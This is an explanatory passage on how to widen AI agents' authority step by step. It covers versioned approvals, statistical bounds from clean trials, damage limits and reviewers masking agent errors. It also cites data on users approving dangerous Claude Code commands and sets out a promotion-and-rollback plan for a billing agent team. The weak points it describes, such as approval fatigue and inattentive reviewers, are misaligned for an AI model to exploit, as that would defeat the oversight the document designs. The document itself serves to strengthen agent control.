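The system also gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. Suppose the release agent gets approval for a deployment under version 41, and the deployment waits in a queue. If new evidence then narrows the agent's authority, the number changes to 42, and the gate in front of the customers' machines rejects the old approval. Without this check, the deployment could go ahead on evidence that had lapsed while it waited.

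Shajari tested the software in a simulated share-trading business, using scripted scenarios that covered denying actions by default, shrinking and restoring authority, and rejecting outdated orders. The tests are evidence that the software follows its rules in one setting, but Shajari does not claim they show that it prevents harm in others.

### How much a clean record proves

Weber and Taneja leave the batch size open, but statistics can tell the engineer how much a given number of successes proves. If an agent fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is only 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05 gives

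*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could still be 3%, or 300 failures in 10,000 actions. It may well be much lower, but 100 runs are too few to show that. A single failure in *n* runs raises the upper bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the agent would then need about 158 runs to support the same 3% bound.

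The bound is reliable only if the trials resemble the work the agent will do, someone notices when the agent fails, and one trial does not affect the next. Running the same easy repair 100 times provides little evidence about other repairs.

Repeated attempts at the test also weaken it. An agent that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. If the engineer tries 20 slightly different versions, all with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. The engineer should therefore retest the chosen version on cases that weren't used to choose it.

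### Why rare disasters need a limit on damage

A track record can't rule out rare disasters within a reasonable time. To show that fewer than one deployment in 100,000 goes badly wrong, the release agent would need about 300,000 clean deployments. At ten a week, that would take more than 570 years.

The engineer can instead limit how much one failure can cost. If a failure costs at most *L* and the agent has completed *n* clean trials, the expected loss per action is probably below 3*L*/*n*. To keep that loss under an acceptable amount *A*, the agent needs

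*n* ≥ 3*L*/*A*.

Suppose the engineer accepts an expected loss of $20 per deployment. The release agent then needs 30,000 clean trials if a bad deployment could cost $200,000, but only 300 if limits hold the damage to $2,000.

The limit has to cover all the damage an agent can do before somebody intervenes. An agent that makes a $10 mistake on each of 200 invoices causes $2,000 of damage. Ordinary software should enforce the limit, rather than the agent's instructions. Some harms, such as revealing customers' medical details, can't be meaningfully priced, so a small expected loss is a poor reason to grant a decision right that risks them.

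### When review hides an agent's errors

Good reviewers can make a deteriorating agent look reliable. If a coder gets 10% of its repairs wrong and reviewers catch and fix 90% of those errors, only 1% of the finished repairs are faulty. If the coder's error rate doubles to 20%, the rate in finished work rises to 2%. In 100 repairs, the coder makes ten more mistakes, but customers see only one more, which could easily be chance.

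Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If *s* is the share of work the agent gets right by itself and *c* is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the share of finished work that is right is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*.

An engineer who gives a coding agent more authority because its finished work is good is partly crediting it for its reviewers' corrections. This becomes a problem when the added authority means the agent's work is no longer reviewed. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy that relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. The simulations use the same assumptions as the theory, so they illustrate the problem more than they measure its size in real companies.

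Decisions to widen an agent's authority should therefore be based on its work before anyone corrects it. The billing team can save each repair as the coder first submitted it, along with the tester's verdict on that version.

Even then, the engineer learns only about errors that somebody found. In the example, the coder makes 10 errors and the reviewers report about 9. They would also report 9 if the coder made 20 errors and they caught only 45% of them. The engineer can tell the two cases apart by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. Weber and Taneja also recommend planted checks, because a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

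Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that users often approve dangerous commands when an agent asks for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user before it runs a command. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one request per session displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

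In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. Plans probably need changing more often than single commands do, but people may also examine one substantial decision more carefully than a hundred small ones. If so, that is a reason to ask the engineer for fewer, larger approvals.

Azevedo's formula also shows when the engineer can move from checking everything to checking a sample. If finished work must be right at least a share *t* of the time, reviewers have to check at least this share of it:

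(*t* − *s*)/((1 − *s*)*c*).

If the target is 98% accuracy and reviewers catch 90% of errors, a coder that is right 80% of the time needs all its work reviewed. At 90% accuracy, 89% of the work still needs review. The share falls to 37% at 97% accuracy, and at 98% no review is needed to meet the target. Reviewing a sample therefore becomes useful only when the agent's uncorrected work is already close to the target.

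### Why agents that pass alone need a test as a team

A team of agents can do things that none of its members can do alone. Zheng and colleagues describe a system that repairs gaps in drilling data. They placed each specialist agent at the third of their five capability levels but the whole system at the fourth, because its supervisor agent could find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair job in sequence. They limited the system's autonomy to the third level because an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt other data. Testing the agents separately would have missed the ability that made this limit necessary.

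A team can also do worse than its members' test results suggest, because each agent's work depends on the inputs it receives. Azevedo models an agent's effective skill as its own skill multiplied by the quality of its inputs. If a coder makes the right repair 95% of the time when the fault report is correct, and the planner's reports are correct 90% of the time, the coder succeeds in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.90). A test that gives the coder only correct reports would still show 95%.

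For the same reason, giving one agent wider authority can invalidate another agent's test. The coders rarely see a bad report while the engineer corrects the planner's work, so when the engineer stops, they receive mistakes that their tests never included. In one of Azevedo's simulations, quality fell in all three branches that depended on a reviewing agent's work when that work was no longer corrected.

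The engineer should retest the whole team whenever a member gains authority, loses a reviewer or receives a new model. The test should use the agents' real messages and a copy of the real system, and include problems such as a wrong fault report, a lost message or a password that expires halfway through. If each of five agents has completed 100 clean trials alone, those 500 trials don't show how rare failures are when they occur only in joint work, such as a coder and a tester misreading the same rule.

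### How users widen authority in practice

Most users don't follow procedures like these. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Like Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, stepping in later works only if the user notices the problem in time and can undo the action.

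The figures don't show that users gave the agent wider authority because it performed well. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting they preferred. Unhappy users may also have given up long before their 750th session. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. That is better evidence that less intervention can accompany better results, but improvements in the model could explain both changes.

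Agents are working longer without supervision mainly in their longest turns, which few users will watch in full. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic also examined almost a million individual actions by agents its customers built. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 actions, seemed irreversible. A language model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

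Users often widen an agent's authority all at once instead of in steps, which is the main difference from a promotion ladder. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks by August 2026. A user who switches to this mode after watching an agent edit files well for a month may also let it delete them.

### A promotion plan for the billing team

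The following plan combines parts of the schemes above to move the billing team from the narrow grant towards the wide one. Its numbers are invented, and nobody has tested it. Suppose the team makes 100 repairs a week, the company has 20,000 customers, and each wrong invoice costs $10 to correct.

The planner's right to merge a repair, for example, can pass through Larsen and Moghaddam's four levels. The engineer still controls deployment, so a bad merge costs at most about $500 in time to find and undo. If the engineer accepts an expected loss of $5 per merge, the planner needs 3 × 500/5, or 300, clean decisions.

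In the **shadow** step, the planner spends three weeks recording whether it would merge each repair before it learns the engineer's decision. It must accept no faulty repair in 300 decisions. One wrong acceptance raises the requirement to about 475 decisions. The engineer also adds 60 repairs with planted faults. If the planner rejects all 60, it probably misses at most 5% of faults of that kind. It must also accept at least 90% of the good repairs, so that it can't pass by rejecting everything.

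In the **Assist** step, the planner merges 50 repairs, each with the engineer's approval. This tests the software as much as the planner's judgement. The engineer also practises reversing the step by undoing a merge and withdrawing the planner's password. Larsen and Moghaddam likewise want a company to pass such a drill before extending a pilot to another department.

In the **sampled checks** step, the planner merges a repair alone after the tester passes it, and the engineer checks a random quarter of the merges. The planner returns to assist mode if two of the last 50 checked merges were faulty, which catches sudden failure, or if more than six of the last 300 were faulty, which catches gradual decline. It also returns immediately if it merges a repair that the tester has not passed.

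These triggers will sometimes be wrong. If the planner's true error rate is 1%, the first trigger has about a 9% chance of going off in any given set of 50 merges. If the rate is 10%, the chance is about 97%. The second trigger has about a 3% chance of unnecessarily demoting a planner with a 1% error rate in a set of 300, and about an 80% chance of going off if the rate is 3%. A false alarm gives the engineer some extra approvals to do, so it is reasonable to accept a few.

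**Full authority.** After 300 checked merges without a demotion, the engineer reduces checks to one merge in 20 but still plants occasional faults. This authority expires after six months, or as soon as the planner's model, instructions or tools change.

The other rights follow the same levels, and the table shows what differs. The engineer completes one row before starting the next, and tests the whole team each time.

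| New right | Test and threshold | Limit on damage | Trigger and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders edit any billing file | 300 past faults, with no edit outside the billing program | Work stays on a separate copy | Any edit outside the program: discard the copy and return to named files |
| Planner merges repairs | As described above | Nothing reaches customers without the engineer | As described above: undo the merge and return to assist mode |
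| Release agent deploys to 1% of customers | 300 rehearsals by the whole team without a wrong invoice, then 30 approved deployments | 200 customers, or $2,000 | Any wrong invoice: reinstall the old version and return to approvals |
| Release agent deploys to all customers, starting with 1% | 300 clean deployments to 1%; a checking program finds all of 60 planted invoice faults | Deployment stops at 1% unless the program passes the invoices | Any wrong invoice outside the first 1%: reinstall the old version and return to the 1% limit |
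| Planner and release agent buy outside services | 300 proposed purchases, none of which the engineer would refuse | $20 per purchase, within one shared monthly budget | Any purchase the engineer would refuse: cancel it and return to approvals |
| Coders edit one more of the company's programs | The first test again, on that program, with its owner's consent | Its owner approves each merge | Any unapproved edit: withdraw access to that program |

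Deployment to all customers needs the most care. As calculated above, relying on a record alone would require 30,000 clean deployments, or more than 50 years at ten a week. The checking program makes a shorter record usable. After 300 clean deployments, the failure rate is probably at most 1%, and after finding 60 planted faults, the program probably misses at most 5%. The expected loss per deployment is then at most about $120, which is 0.01 × $2,000 for the first customers plus 0.01 × 0.05 × $200,000 for the rest.

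The $120 is six times the $20 the engineer was willing to accept. The engineer could keep the final approval, hold invoices for a day so that mistakes cost less, or accept the $120 if reviewing each deployment costs more. The calculation also assumes that the program doesn't tend to miss the same faults as the agents, so the program should be ordinary software that recalculates the invoices, not another agent on the same model.

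The wide grant also allows deployment at any hour. The engineer should allow this only after a drill in which the software detects a bad version at night and reinstalls the old one with nobody on duty.

The plan should leave out the part of the wide grant that lets each coder merge its own changes. A long clean record would show that a coder rarely makes mistakes, but its changes would still need a second check in case it made one. If waiting for the planner becomes too slow, each coder can merge the other's repairs after passing the same test as the planner.
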